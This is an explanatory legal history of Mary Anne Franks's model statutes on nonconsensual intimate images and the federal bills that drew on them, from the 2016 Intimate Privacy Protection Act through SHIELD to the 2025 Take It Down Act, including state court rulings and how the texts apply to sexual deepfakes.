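# Mary Anne Franks and the federal intimate-image bills that preceded deepfake law

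## What was missing from federal law in 2013, and what did Franks propose?

Mary Anne Franks is an American law professor who works on laws against nonconsensual intimate images, which are nude or sexual images of identifiable people, shared without their consent. Older sources, including most of Franks's own, call them "revenge porn" or "nonconsensual pornography". She was a founding member of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI), a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse. Her CV lists her as its vice-president from 2014 to 2018, legislative director since 2014 and president since 2018. In 2013 she drafted a model statute, a draft law for legislators to copy or adapt. In *"Revenge Porn" Reform* (2017), she described it as the template for the Intimate Privacy Protection Act, a bill that reached Congress in 2016. Congress created a separate federal right to sue in 2022, and the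 later measures on sexual deepfakes, the Take It Down Act and the DEFIANCE Act, reuse parts of these older texts.

In UVA Law's *History of CCRI*, an interview for the group's tenth anniversary, Franks recalled that Holly Jacobs contacted her in 2012. Jacobs's intimate photographs had spread across websites and reached her employer, and police and lawyers kept telling her that nobody had committed a crime. She had found one of Franks's law review articles and wanted to know if that was true. It was true in most places, and Jacobs asked Franks to help change the law. Franks had never written a statute or lobbied for one, but she put Jacobs in touch with Danielle Citron, another law professor, and started drafting.

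### Crimes, civil claims and Section 230

The government prosecutes a crime, and a court can punish it with prison. In a civil claim, the injured person sues, usually at her own expense, and can win money or a court order. A criminal statute also has to specify the required mental state, meaning what the offender must have known, intended or recklessly ignored. This requirement can differ between parts of the same offense. A law might require that the sender knew he was sending a picture, but only that he should have known the person in it did not consent, which is a negligence standard. Reckless disregard is a stricter standard, which requires that he went ahead despite an obvious risk that she did not consent.

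Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, provides that an online service is not the publisher or speaker of what its users post, and courts have read this as immunity from most civil claims over such posts. It also overrides inconsistent state laws, including criminal laws. In *Criminalizing Revenge Porn*, a 2014 law review article, Citron and Franks give the example of a hacker who submits stolen nude photographs to a revenge porn site. The site's owner would not be liable for displaying them. But Section 230 does not limit federal criminal law, so if Congress made revenge porn a federal crime, federal prosecutors could charge site operators whom states could not prosecute and victims could not sue. Franks also made this point by email to the writer of Gawker's *The Case for Making Revenge Porn a Federal Crime*. Prosecutors would still have to prove every element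 of the offense.

### The gaps Franks found

In *Combating Non-Consensual Pornography*, a working paper dated September 18, Franks (2013) found no federal law that clearly prohibited disclosing sexual images of adults, and only one state law that did, New Jersey's. (In her 2017 article, she counts three states with such laws before 2013.) Existing federal crimes applied only when the offender had also done something else.

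The stalking statute required a course of conduct and an intent to harm, harass or intimidate. Computer fraud law required something like a break-in. The record-keeping rules for pornography covered performers' ages but not whether they had agreed to publication. The Video Voyeurism Prevention Act of 2004 came closest, because its definition of "capture" included broadcasting an image. But it applied only in the "special maritime and territorial jurisdiction" of the United States, a narrow set of places under direct federal control. It also did not make clear whether a person who gave a picture to a partner still had a reasonable expectation of privacy in it.

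The prosecution of Hunter Moore illustrates the gap in computer fraud law. In December 2013 federal prosecutors indicted Moore, who ran a well-known revenge porn site, for conspiring to hack into people's accounts and steal their nude photographs. As Citron and Franks pointed out, he faced no charge for publishing them.

Franks traced much of this to a mistake about consent. The law treated consent to a sexual image as absolute, though in other matters consent depends on context. A patient who tells a doctor about an illness, for example, has not agreed to its publication. Citron and Franks describe a woman they call Jane, whose boyfriend photographed her naked after promising that only he would see the pictures. After they broke up, he posted them with her contact details, and strangers began calling. Police told her that a single post was not harassment under her state's law. He might have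 faced charges for publishing the photographs if he had taken them secretly.

Civil law also had gaps. Section 230 doesn't block copyright claims, but the copyright belongs to whoever took the photograph, so these claims help only victims who took their own. Sexual harassment law has little force outside workplaces and schools. Tort law, the general law of civil wrongs, let victims sue the person who posted the image if they could identify him and prove he did it. Franks thought even this a poor remedy. A lawsuit takes time and money, often spreads the image further, and frequently ends with a defendant who cannot pay. Most victims want the image removed first, and damages don't guarantee that.

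Civil suits sometimes succeeded. Citron and Franks report a $425,000 award in Hawaii to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted her pictures on twenty-three adult sites. They base their claim that such results are rare on what victims and lawyers told them, and give no figures on suits filed or damages collected. They also argue that if civil remedies deterred people, reports of victimization would not be rising. This argument is weaker because, by their own account, victims had only recently begun to come forward, which would raise the number of reports anyway.

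### The model statutes of September 2013

The Franks working paper contains a model state law and two federal options. The model law would make it a crime to disclose a photograph, film or other reproduction showing another person's intimate parts or that person having sex. It would apply only if the person shown had not consented and had a reasonable expectation of privacy. It states that someone who lets a partner take or keep an image retains that expectation against anyone outside the relationship. It would exempt ordinary police and court work and voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings.

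Option 1 for Congress was to make it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, to use the mail, the internet or other interstate channels to produce or disclose a "sexually graphic visual depiction of an individual" without consent. It specified no mental state. It also borrowed the phrase "course of conduct" from the stalking law, so a defendant who posted only once could have argued that the crime required more than a single act. Option 2 rewrote the voyeurism statute so that the expectation of privacy expressly covered images kept within a confidential relationship. But its opening words kept the existing territorial limit, so read literally, it would have preserved the restriction Franks had just criticized. The paper is labeled "work in progress", and both the borrowed phrase and the territorial limit look like drafting slips.

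Franks deliberately left out an intent-to-harm requirement, which would punish sharing only if the sharer meant to harass or harm the person shown. She had criticized a failed Florida bill for including one. People who run revenge porn sites want money, notoriety or traffic and often have never met the people in the pictures, so they could plausibly deny any wish to hurt them. Lee Rowland of the American Civil Liberties Union disagreed, telling the Daily Dot that a law "at minimum, must include a requirement of malicious intent". Rowland did not think a law against merely sharing an image could survive a First Amendment challenge.

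Franks gave five reasons why a criminal ban on sharing intimate images without consent could be consistent with the First Amendment. Criminal law already punishes stalking, threats and voyeurism, even when they take expressive form. Speech on purely private matters gets less protection than speech on public ones. She argued that the images count as obscenity, which the First Amendment does not protect. Most courts accept civil claims for publishing private facts, and criminal defendants have more safeguards than civil ones. Finally, she said the practice is a form of discrimination because it mainly affects women and girls.

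These arguments are of unequal strength, as the changes in Franks's 2014 article with Citron show. Its First Amendment section omits the discrimination argument. It also weakens the obscenity argument, from the working paper's claim that the images "easily" qualify as patently offensive to a claim that they "could". Citron and Franks relied more on privacy, and especially on *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), in which the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about teachers' pay. The Court stressed that the subject was of public concern and left open how it would treat purely private information. Citron and Franks based their argument on that open question, citing lower courts that had allowed civil claims over sex tapes. Their inference is reasonable, but in 2014 the Supreme Court had not ruled on a law like the one they proposed.

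### What changed by July 2014

The state model had gained the word "intentionally" by October 14, 2013, when the lawyer Mark Bennett attacked it in Bennett & Bennett's *Are Statutes Criminalizing Revenge Porn Constitutional* (2013). Fifteen months later, Bennett & Bennett (2015) printed the October 2013 text next to one from July 2014.

| | October 2013 | July 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Act of sharing | "intentionally discloses" | "knowingly disclose" |
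| Mental state about consent | none stated | "knows or should have known" there was none |
| Person shown | "another person" | "another, identifiable person" |
| Reasonable expectation of privacy | required | not mentioned |
| Sexual conduct | intercourse, including oral and anal | also masturbation; list left open |
| Buttocks | included | left out |
| Public-interest exception | none | included |

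Dropping the expectation of privacy widened the crime, since prosecutors no longer had to prove that element. Most of the other changes narrowed the crime. The public-interest exception mattered most for the press and for people in disputes with politicians. Citron and Franks thought a law with such an exception would not apply to Sydney Leathers, for example, who released explicit pictures that Anthony Weiner had sent her, at a time when he was running for mayor of New York. Under the October 2013 text, her only protection would have been the argument that Weiner had no reasonable expectation of privacy.

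Bennett criticized Franks's lack of candor as well as the content of her proposal. He wrote that she had seemed sure of the first text, and "then she quietly changed it". He opened with a harsher comment from a reader who signed as SHG and accused her of adding the exception without admitting any flaw, then claiming that it cured every First Amendment problem. The last accusation is wrong, at least about her article with Citron, which states that such an exception "would not alleviate overbreadth problems" (the risk that a law also catches protected speech).

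The word "quietly" is fairer, but only partly, because the new wording was public by May 2014 in a short guide Franks wrote, the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative's *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014). The guide offers legislators two state models, one with the expectation of privacy and one without, and does not explain why there are two. Both include a public-interest exception. In the UVA Law interview, Franks said she had put the model on a legal blog in 2013, where many readers criticized it, and that she "took those criticisms, refined some of the things" in it while keeping the main idea. She did not name the changes. *Drafting an Effective “Revenge Porn” Law* (Franks, 2021) gives a reason for one of them, saying that "reasonable expectation of privacy" has so many associations from the law on police searches that it might create more ambiguity than it resolves. By then the model again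 included the phrase, as an optional clause in brackets, and had replaced "should have known" with "recklessly disregarded".

Bennett & Bennett (2015) argued that the July text would cover people who innocently share naked baby pictures. The text did not clearly avoid this problem, because a baby cannot consent and none of the exceptions is written for parents. Franks had used nearly the same example, a mother posting a bath photograph, against the Florida bill, which at least required a purpose to harass.

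The federal model also changed. The version in the May 2014 Cyber Civil Rights Initiative guide covers anyone who knowingly discloses an image and "knows or should have known" that the person shown did not consent. Citron would have required actual knowledge. The maximum sentence rose from one year to two, which makes the offense a felony rather than a misdemeanor under federal law. Jacobs's experience suggests why that matters, because Florida prosecutors dropped the case against her former boyfriend when they could not justify a search warrant for a misdemeanor. The new draft would also let victims sue the perpetrator in federal court for damages and attorneys' fees, so Franks's objection was to relying on lawsuits alone. The draft's last heading is for a safe harbor for "information content providers", but there is no text beneath it.

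### Three test images

Three examples show how far this wording reaches: an authentic image, meaning a real private photograph of the victim; a face swap, which puts the victim's face on another person's naked body; and a generated nude, which software creates entirely, with the victim's face. Later federal bills would call the face swap and the generated nude "digital forgeries", their term for realistic sexual images of a real person that software made or altered. These are commonly called sexual deepfakes.

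All versions of the model were written for authentic images, though slips in the first federal drafts could have caused trouble in court. The 2014 texts fit face swaps badly. They require an image of an identifiable person "whose intimate parts are exposed", and define those parts as the naked genitals, pubic area or female nipple "of the person". In a face swap, the victim is identifiable, but the body belongs to someone else, who is probably not identifiable and, if the body came from commercial pornography, falls under an exception. A prosecutor could reply that the picture as a whole shows the victim exposed. Option 1 of 2013 leaves more room for that argument because it refers to a "depiction of an individual" that reveals the intimate areas of "an individual", without clearly requiring the two to be the same person. On a strict reading, even Option 1 doesn't cover a generated nude,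 since nobody's body is exposed.

Federal law already had wording for altered images. Option 1 took its definition of "visual depiction" from section 2256 of the federal criminal code, which defines child pornography. As Citron and Franks noted, that law also covers images "created, adapted, or modified" so that they appear to depict an identifiable minor. Franks did not extend that part to adults. In the UVA Law interview, she described the problem ten years earlier as the release of "actual private photos", and deepfakes as one of the forms of exploitation that came next.

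## What would the 2016 Intimate Privacy Protection Act have made a crime, and did the objections hold?

Representative Jackie Speier, a California Democrat, introduced a version of Franks's model statute in the House on July 14, 2016, three years after Franks drafted it. The *Intimate Privacy Protection Act of 2016* (H.R. 5896) would have made it a federal crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to distribute a nude or sexual image of an identifiable person with reckless disregard for that person's lack of consent. Critics objected most to the bill's lack of an intent-to-harm requirement.

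Franks calls her model the template for the bill, and press reports from 2016 say she was also directly involved in drafting it. BuzzFeed News' *Congress Wants To Criminalize Revenge Porn* reported that she had helped shape the effort in Congress. A hostile blog post, Simple Justice's *Rep. Jackie Speier Finally Reveals Her Scheme To Destroy The Internet*, reproduces a U.S. News report that she "is helping to draft the legislation" and a later story saying she helped draft the bill. The news reports don't identify particular wording as hers. The blog post credits her with "bona fide" in the bill's public-interest exception but gives no source.

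Franks also told a reporter that a dozen constitutional experts had said the bill passed First Amendment scrutiny. Speier's office named one, the law school dean Erwin Chemerinsky. According to Simple Justice, Franks's list included the law professor Neil Richards, who replied that he had not been consulted before the discussion draft came out and would prefer that the bill require intent rather than recklessness. The claim of a dozen endorsements therefore looks inflated.

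The bill had six cosponsors from both parties, and The Washington Times (2016) listed Twitter and Facebook among the bill's supporters. Speier had been promising the bill for about two and a half years and said that winning over Silicon Valley companies had caused the delay. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, called it "narrowly crafted". Thirty-four states already had their own laws, but ITIF's Daniel Castro told BuzzFeed News that local police varied in how well they understood these cases, and that a federal crime would take the cases away from them.

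The House sent the bill to its Judiciary Committee, where it died when that Congress ended in January 2017. Mitchell (2019), in *The Privacy Hierarchy*, describes the ENOUGH Act, a 2017 Senate bill, as a repackaged version of it. As of April 2022, still no federal crime specifically covered nonconsensual intimate images, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Civil Action for Disclosure of Intimate Images* (2022).

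### The offense, element by element

The bill covered anyone who "knowingly uses" the mail, the internet or another channel of interstate commerce to distribute an image. It would have placed the new crime directly after the voyeurism statute in the federal code, but without that statute's territorial limit. It also left out the phrase "course of conduct", so a single post would have been enough. Franks's 2013 drafts had included both the limit and the phrase, apparently by mistake.

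The person shown had to be identifiable, either from the image or from information displayed with it. A headless nude would count if the poster added the woman's name and phone number. The image had to show the person engaging in sexually explicit conduct, or show "the naked genitals or post-pubescent female nipple of the person".

Mark Bennett, the lawyer who had attacked Franks's earlier drafts, thought that "identifiable" applied only to the part about sexual conduct. On his reading, which Simple Justice quotes, sharing a nude of someone nobody could recognize would be a crime. He seems to have overlooked the word "the" in "the person", which must refer to someone already mentioned, and the only person the sentence has mentioned is identifiable. The sentence is still badly built, because read strictly, "the person" is also already engaging in sexual conduct, which would make the part about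 nudity redundant. Bennett's earlier complaint about naked baby pictures also still applied.

The bill required prosecutors to prove more about the sharer's state of mind than Franks's 2014 federal model, under which it was enough that the sharer should have known the person pictured had not consented. Suppose a man forwards a picture of a stranger, believing it is commercial pornography. Under the 2014 model, a jury could convict him if a reasonable person would have realized that she had not consented. Under the bill, prosecutors would have to prove that he recognized that risk and forwarded the picture anyway. The bill also raised the maximum sentence from two years to five and dropped the model's right for victims to sue.

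The bill's official title refers to a "private, visual depiction", but the word "private" does not appear in the offense. Prosecutors would not have had to prove that the person shown had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Instead, the bill relied on exceptions to protect people who share images that are not really private:

- The law enforcement exception covered lawful police, prison and intelligence work, people reporting unlawful activity, and subpoenas and court orders.
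- The exception for voluntary exposure applied if it took place in public or in a lawful commercial setting. It would cover a streaker, for example, or a professional pornographic film.
- The public-interest exception applied to images whose disclosure "is in the bona fide public interest". The bill did not define the phrase.

Techdirt's *Federal Revenge Porn Bill Not As Bad As It Could Have Been* applied the bill to the case of the singer Lenny Kravitz, who had accidentally exposed himself at a concert the year before. Many people shared the pictures. The second exception would not have protected them, because the exposure was public but involuntary. They would have had to argue that they saw no risk that he objected, or that the public had a genuine interest in the pictures. A prosecution seems very unlikely, but the bill's wording does not rule one out.

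Of the three test images, the bill clearly covered only the authentic one. As with Franks's 2014 texts, the naked body in a face swap or a generated nude is not that "of the person", and the victim is not the one having sex. A prosecutor could point out that the bill covered photographs and videos produced by "electronic, mechanical, or other means", and that its definition of sexually explicit conduct, borrowed from section 2256 of the criminal code, included simulated conduct. But "simulated" ordinarily refers to people pretending to have sex on camera, and the bill, like Franks's drafts, did not borrow section 2256's language on altered images. Courts also tend to resolve serious doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favor.

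### The exemption for websites

Franks had wanted a federal criminal law partly because Section 230 does not protect websites from federal criminal prosecution. She told U.S. News that under the bill sites "wouldn't be able to raise the special Section 230 defense". She was right, but the bill gave them a separate defense, which exempted online services from liability for other people's content unless the service "intentionally promotes or solicits content that it knows to be in violation" of the new law.

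The bill did not require anyone to remove images, and a social network that left one up after a complaint would normally have been exempt, because ignoring a complaint is neither promoting nor soliciting. The obvious targets were the owners of revenge porn sites. To convict an owner, a prosecutor would have had to prove that he promoted or solicited the content and knew it was illegal, whereas recklessness was enough to convict the person who uploaded it. An owner who invited users to send pictures of their former girlfriends, and asked no questions, could admit soliciting the pictures but deny knowing they were illegal.

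These terms help explain how Facebook and Twitter could support the bill. Techdirt, which thought it probably unconstitutional, welcomed the exemption and recalled that some of the people involved had once talked openly about undermining Section 230. (A 2024 bill with the same name, H.R. 9187, is a different proposal, which would amend Section 230 itself.)

### The dispute over intent

Franks and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had already disagreed in Florida about whether the law should require intent to harm. In December 2013, WLRN's *In Florida, 'Revenge Porn' Is A Moving Target* reported that she was drafting model legislation for a state senator, David Simmons, who wanted to punish sharing only when the sharer meant to harass or harm, an approach the Florida ACLU also preferred. Franks replied that the victim suffers whatever the intent, and that requiring intent to harm might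 make a law easier to attack under the First Amendment.

Lee Rowland of the national ACLU renewed the objection when Speier's bill appeared, telling BuzzFeed News that the law should apply to people who "maliciously and intentionally invade another person's privacy", not to "anyone who shares nudity without first getting a permission slip". Bennett pointed out that Danielle Citron, Franks's coauthor, had herself called for statutes that punish only those who act "knowingly and maliciously".

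Franks answered that some people share these images to be funny or entertaining, and that this should be illegal too. Carrie Goldberg, a lawyer who works on such cases, added money, fame and boredom to the list of motives. Mitchell gives three examples. Craig Brittain said he ran a revenge porn site for entertainment and money, and didn't want anyone "shamed or hurt". Members of a Penn State fraternity posted photographs of unconscious naked women on a private Facebook page, which they defended as satire. The hackers who leaked celebrities' nude photographs in 2014 wanted Bitcoin.

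Techdirt thought any court would probably treat running a revenge porn site for money as malice. That might work under a statute that required only malice, but many state laws instead require an intent to harass, intimidate or coerce, which someone like Brittain could plausibly deny. Techdirt's answer also doesn't cover the fraternity, whose members weren't selling anything.

In her 2017 article, Franks also accused the ACLU of inconsistency because it had supported the Geolocational Privacy and Surveillance Act, a bill that would have made it a crime to disclose people's location data without their consent. Mitchell, then a student at Franks's law school who thanks her for guidance, devoted an article to comparing the two bills. The comparison is awkward for the ACLU, but it doesn't settle what the First Amendment requires, since Congress had not passed the location bill either and no court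 had ruled on it.

Legal scholars also disagreed. A law review note, *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, cites Eugene Volokh and John Humbach for the view that a motive requirement makes these laws more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. But Humbach apparently thought no ban of this kind could be constitutional, so he can't be counted as an ally of Franks.

### How five state high courts ruled

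No court ever ruled on Speier's bill, but the highest courts of five states later ruled on similar state laws. Judges apply different tests to laws that restrict speech. Under strict scrutiny, a law must serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Under intermediate scrutiny, the interest only has to be substantial, and the law must not burden much more speech than necessary.

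| State | Scrutiny | Result | Mental state about consent | Intent to harm required? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vermont (2018–19) | Strict | Law upheld, charge dismissed | Knowledge | Yes |
| Illinois (2019) | Intermediate | Law upheld, 5–2 | Knew or should have known | No |
| Minnesota (2020) | Strict | Law upheld | Knew or should have known | No, but intent to harass makes it a felony |
| Texas (2021) | Strict | Law upheld, no precedent set | Recklessness | No |
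| Indiana (2022) | Strict | Law upheld | Should have known | No |

Courts upheld all five laws, including four whose basic crime required no intent to harm, even though Rowland had argued that a law should apply only to malicious sharing. The rulings don't bind federal courts, and some are better precedents for Speier's bill than others.

In *The People of the State of Illinois v. Bethany Austin* (2019), the Illinois Supreme Court discussed motive at length. Austin had seen nude pictures of a neighbor in her fiancé's text messages, which reached her iPad through a shared account. After the couple broke up, he told family and friends that she was crazy. She wrote a letter giving her version of events and attached four of the pictures. She said she was defending herself, so an intent-to-harm requirement might have protected her.

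The majority held that the victim loses the same privacy whatever the sharer's objective. This is essentially Franks's argument, and the opinion repeatedly quotes her 2017 article. The majority then added that the law "implicitly includes an illicit motive or malicious purpose", because such a motive is inherent in sharing an intimate image without consent. This second point is much less convincing. If every offender has a bad motive by definition, a motive requirement can't separate malicious sharers from thoughtless ones, which is why the ACLU wanted it.

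The Illinois court also applied the easier test, although both sides had assumed strict scrutiny would apply. Two dissenting justices would have used strict scrutiny and struck the law down. Austin asked the U.S. Supreme Court to require a specific intent to cause harm. The Court declined to hear the case in 2020, without ruling on the question.

Minnesota's decision supports Franks more strongly because the law there passed the harder test. Michael Casillas had used his former girlfriend's login details to get a video of her having sex with another man, and he sent it to 44 people. The Minnesota Court of Appeals had reversed his conviction and struck down the law because it did not require intent to harm and required only negligence about consent. Media Coalition's *Minnesota v. Casillas* describes a brief in which booksellers, publishers and press photographers made the same two objections.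 Speier's bill would have answered only the second objection, because it required recklessness rather than negligence.

In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court rejected both objections and upheld the law. It relied on the law's precise definitions, its seven exemptions, and the requirement that the sharing be deliberate and without consent. The court described the burden on the sharer bluntly: "Simply ask permission." This is almost a direct reply to Rowland's remark about permission slips. But prosecutors had charged Casillas with the felony version of the crime, alleging that he intended to harass, so the court was not considering the case of a well-meaning defendant.

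Franks had claimed in 2013 that these images are obscene and so fall outside the First Amendment. The Minnesota court disagreed, giving the example of a man who, against his wife's wishes, shares a picture of her breastfeeding. The Congressional Research Service found that all five courts thought the laws covered some protected speech. The privacy argument succeeded, as Franks and Citron had expected in 2014. Their side also supplied some of the evidence. The Minnesota court took its estimate of how common the problem is from a brief by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, whose survey found that one in eight participants had been victims or had received threats.

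Texas's law had the mental-state requirement closest to the one in Speier's bill. An appeals court struck it down in 2018. One problem that court found, according to the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas (2023), was that the law required no intent to harm. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals reversed in *Ex Parte Jordan Jones* (2021). According to the Congressional Research Service, it read the law as requiring recklessness about consent, the same standard as in the bill. The Texas Tribune's *Texas Court of Criminal Appeals upholds “revenge porn” law* (2021) reported a stricter standard, that the sharer must have known he lacked permission. The court chose not to publish the opinion, so nobody can cite it as precedent, according to Courthouse News.

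*Vermont v. VanBuren* doesn't settle the argument about intent, because Vermont's law required an intent to harm and the court expressly left open whether the Constitution requires one. The case matters more for a part of Speier's bill that drew less attention. Rebekah VanBuren had found nude pictures that another woman had sent to Anthony Coon, and posted them on Facebook from his account. She asked the police officer whether the woman had "learned her lesson".

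The court upheld the law but agreed that the charge should be dismissed. The woman was not in a relationship with Coon when she sent the pictures, and prosecutors had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private or that she had asked him to, so they could not show that she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Speier's bill would not have required them to show this, and VanBuren could probably have been convicted under it.

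This was a more serious weakness than the missing intent requirement. The Congressional Research Service lists the expectation of privacy among the features that helped the Minnesota, Texas and Vermont laws survive strict scrutiny. The Illinois law similarly covered only images that a reasonable person would understand were meant to stay private. To defend Speier's bill, the government would have had to persuade a court that its exceptions served the same purpose. One of them was for a "bona fide public interest," which the bill never defined.

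## How did the SHIELD Act change the crime, and what of it reached the Take It Down Act?

Unlike Speier's 2016 bill, every later version that passed either chamber of Congress made a reasonable expectation of privacy part of the crime. The change first appeared in the U.S. Senate's *ENOUGH Act* (2017), which Kamala Harris, Richard Burr and Amy Klobuchar introduced that November. According to Morris (2017), Facebook and Twitter supported it, as they had Speier's bill. A sharer would have been guilty only if he knew of, or recklessly disregarded, the lack of consent, the expectation of privacy, and the harm that sharing could cause. Someone who saw the risk of harm and didn't care would have met the harm requirement, so the bill did not require intent to harm.

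Franks told Gizmodo Australia that the bill was "essentially the same" as the 2016 one, though she thought the earlier bill was "clearer and slightly more carefully drafted". That understates the difference, since the newer bill would have given prosecutors two more things to prove. She also disliked the word "harassment" in its full title, because she saw the offense as a violation of privacy. She questioned its coverage of images in "modified format" because she thought manipulated images were an important problem but better treated as defamation.

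### The SHIELD Act of 2019

Speier and John Katko, a New York Republican, introduced the Stopping Harmful Image Exploitation and Limiting Distribution (SHIELD) Act in the House in May 2019. Harris, Burr and Klobuchar followed in July with the U.S. Senate's *SHIELD Act of 2019* (2019). It was largely the ENOUGH Act without the clause on harm or the word "harassment" in the title.

CCRI's head of research wrote in Women's Media Center's *SHIELD Act Would Be First Federal Law on Intimate Image Abuse* that the bill was drafted "in close consultation" with CCRI and used Franks's 2013 model statute as its template. Franks described the same history, from the 2016 bill to SHIELD, in DiResta, Franks and colleagues' *Digital Forgeries, Real Felonies* (2025), a Lawfare podcast. Both accounts come from people at CCRI, and neither identifies a clause that Franks wrote.

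The table shows how the crime, as it applied to images of adults, changed from the 2016 bill to the text the Senate passed in 2024.

| | 2016 bill | SHIELD, 2019 | SHIELD, 2023 committee text | SHIELD, passed by Senate 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of consent to sharing | reckless disregard | knowledge or reckless disregard | knowledge | not stated as an element |
| Expectation of privacy | none required | knowledge or reckless disregard | none required | "knew or reasonably should have known" |
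| Public concern | exception for "bona fide public interest" | no reasonable belief that sharing touches on public concern | image not a matter of public concern | image not a matter of public concern |
| Harm | none required | none required | none required | intended or caused |
| Threats to share | not covered | covered | covered | covered if meant to intimidate, coerce, extort or distress |
| Maximum sentence | 5 years | 5 years | 5 years | 2 years |

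The 2019 text dealt with the main weakness of Speier's first bill, and Rebekah VanBuren, the Vermont defendant, might have escaped conviction under the 2019 version. Its wording on public concern was also more lenient. People who shared an image no longer had to be right that it was newsworthy, as long as their belief was objectively reasonable, and the image only had to "touch upon" a public matter.

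The bill kept the 2016 exemption for websites but changed its limits. A service would still lose the exemption by soliciting illegal content, but no longer by promoting it alone. A service would also lose it by "knowingly and predominantly" distributing such content, which fits a site that consists mostly of nonconsensual intimate images. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the site's owner actually knew the content was illegal.

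The Internet Association's *Statement On The Introduction Of The SHIELD Act In The House* (2019) urged immediate passage on behalf of the internet industry. The ACLU (2019) opposed the bill in a letter to the House Judiciary Committee, arguing that its "unconstitutionally broad sweep" gave police too much discretion and could chill speech on public matters. The objection about speech is hard to reconcile with the public-concern clause, though a cautious publisher might still hesitate to rely on a jury's view of what is reasonable. ProPublica's *SHIELD Act of 2019* (2019) lists 92 House cosponsors, only four of them Republicans, and no major action after June 2019.

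In March 2021 Speier attached the SHIELD Act to the reauthorization of the Violence Against Women Act. Her *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 117-3* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2021) kept the offense as Harris had written it in 2019 but cut the maximum sentence to two years for each victim depicted. The House passed the reauthorization with SHIELD in it that month. The reauthorization that Congress enacted in 2022 included a civil right to sue but no new crime of this kind.

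### How harm became part of the crime

The next version, S. 412, began without any condition about harm. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative (CCRI) defends that choice in a May 2023 explainer, *The 2023 SHIELD (S.412) Act*. The explainer reports that nearly 80 percent of perpetrators act with no particular intent to harm, and gives examples such as California Highway Patrol officers who passed around an arrested woman's pictures as a "game". The 80 percent figure comes from CCRI's own research, and people who admit to sharing such images have an obvious reason to deny malice, but the examples don't depend on that figure.

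The explainer is less careful about the First Amendment. It claims these laws have survived "in every single case", which is true of the final rulings but leaves out the earlier defeats in Texas and Minnesota. It also calls the Supreme Court's refusal to hear Bethany Austin's appeal the "strongest possible indication" that the laws raise no significant constitutional problem, although the refusal did not decide whether they are constitutional.

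On July 10, 2024, the Senate replaced the committee's text with a substitute by Klobuchar and passed it by unanimous consent, without debate. The Congressional Record (2024) prints both texts. Under the substitute, sharing an image would be a crime only if the sharer intended harm or the sharing caused harm, "including psychological, financial, or reputational harm".

Because either kind of harm is enough, the substitute does not impose the intent-to-harm requirement that Franks had fought since 2013. A man who posts a former girlfriend's picture as a joke is guilty if it distresses her, even if he never thought about her feelings. On this point the substitute is stricter on defendants than the ENOUGH Act, which required at least recklessness about harm.

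The condition matters most when the victim never finds out. CCRI's explainer mentions male Marines who shared nude photographs of female colleagues in secret Facebook groups. Under the 2019 text, knowingly sharing the pictures would have been a crime if the other elements were present. Under the substitute, prosecutors who could not prove a wish to harm would have to show actual harm, such as damage to a woman's reputation among the men who saw the pictures. That may be possible, but it is an extra burden, and CCRI had used this kind of case to argue against such burdens.

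In other ways the substitute was broader. The committee's version required the sharer to know that the person shown did not consent. The substitute has no express requirement about consent to sharing. It requires instead that the sharer "knew or reasonably should have known" of a reasonable expectation of privacy, which is a negligence standard like the one about consent in Franks's 2014 model. The bill's official title still refers to "reckless disregard for the individual's lack of consent", a test that is no longer part of the offense.

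A court would almost certainly have treated consent as a defense anyway, because under the text, consenting to an image's creation does not establish consent to its distribution, and that provision would be pointless if consent to distribution did not matter. The omission is still strange in a bill about nonconsensual images.

The substitute also settled the old complaint about baby pictures. Its main offense covers only images of adults, and sharing a nude image of a minor is a crime only if the sharer intends to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually.

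The House never voted on S. 412, and the bill expired in January 2025. Representative Jeff Van Drew reintroduced it in February as H.R. 1218, and the U.S. House of Representatives' *SHIELD Act of 2025* (2025) repeats the Senate-passed wording of the offense. The Lobby News' *SHIELD Act of 2025* (2025) lists the bill as pending in the House. By then, most of its criminal provisions were moving toward enactment in the Take It Down Act.

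### What the Take It Down Act copied

President Trump signed the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* on May 19, 2025. Its offense for authentic images of adults repeats four conditions from S. 412 almost word for word: the person had an expectation of privacy, the person did not voluntarily expose what is shown, the image is not a matter of public concern, and there is harm. A separate offense covers digital forgeries.

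| | S. 412 as the Senate passed it | Take It Down Act, authentic images | Take It Down Act, digital forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act of sharing | mailing, or distributing through any interstate channel | publishing through an online service | publishing through an online service |
| Privacy or consent | knew or should have known of a reasonable expectation of privacy | same as S. 412 | published without consent |
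| Voluntary exposure in a public or commercial setting | not a crime | not a crime | not a crime |
| Matter of public concern | not a crime | not a crime | not a crime |
| Harm | intended or caused | intended or caused | intended or caused |
| Maximum sentence, adult victim | 2 years | 2 years | 2 years |
| Maximum for threats, adult victim | 2 years | 2 years | 18 months |
| Images of oneself | exempt if shared reasonably and in good faith | exempt | exempt |
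| Online services | exempt unless they solicit or predominantly distribute the content | defense for merely providing access | defense for merely providing access |

Some of the differences narrow the crime. The new law doesn't cover paper mail. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) adds that "publish", which the Act does not define, might not cover sending a picture to one person by email or direct message, though at least one federal court has read publishing more broadly in another part of the same statute. S. 412 avoided this problem by using "distribute".

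The Take It Down Act is tougher on websites than SHIELD because it leaves out SHIELD's exemption. It relies instead on a 1996 defense for companies that only provide access to a network they don't control. The Congressional Research Service thinks this defense is probably narrower than Section 230, though few courts have interpreted it. Prosecutors would still have to prove that a company knowingly published the image.

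The Act also states more clearly than S. 412 that showing a picture to one person is not consent for someone else to publish it. Franks had put much the same principle into her 2013 model law. Techdirt's *Congress Moving Forward On Unconstitutional Take It Down Act* quotes CCRI as saying that the provision on authentic images "closely resembles CCRI's model federal law".

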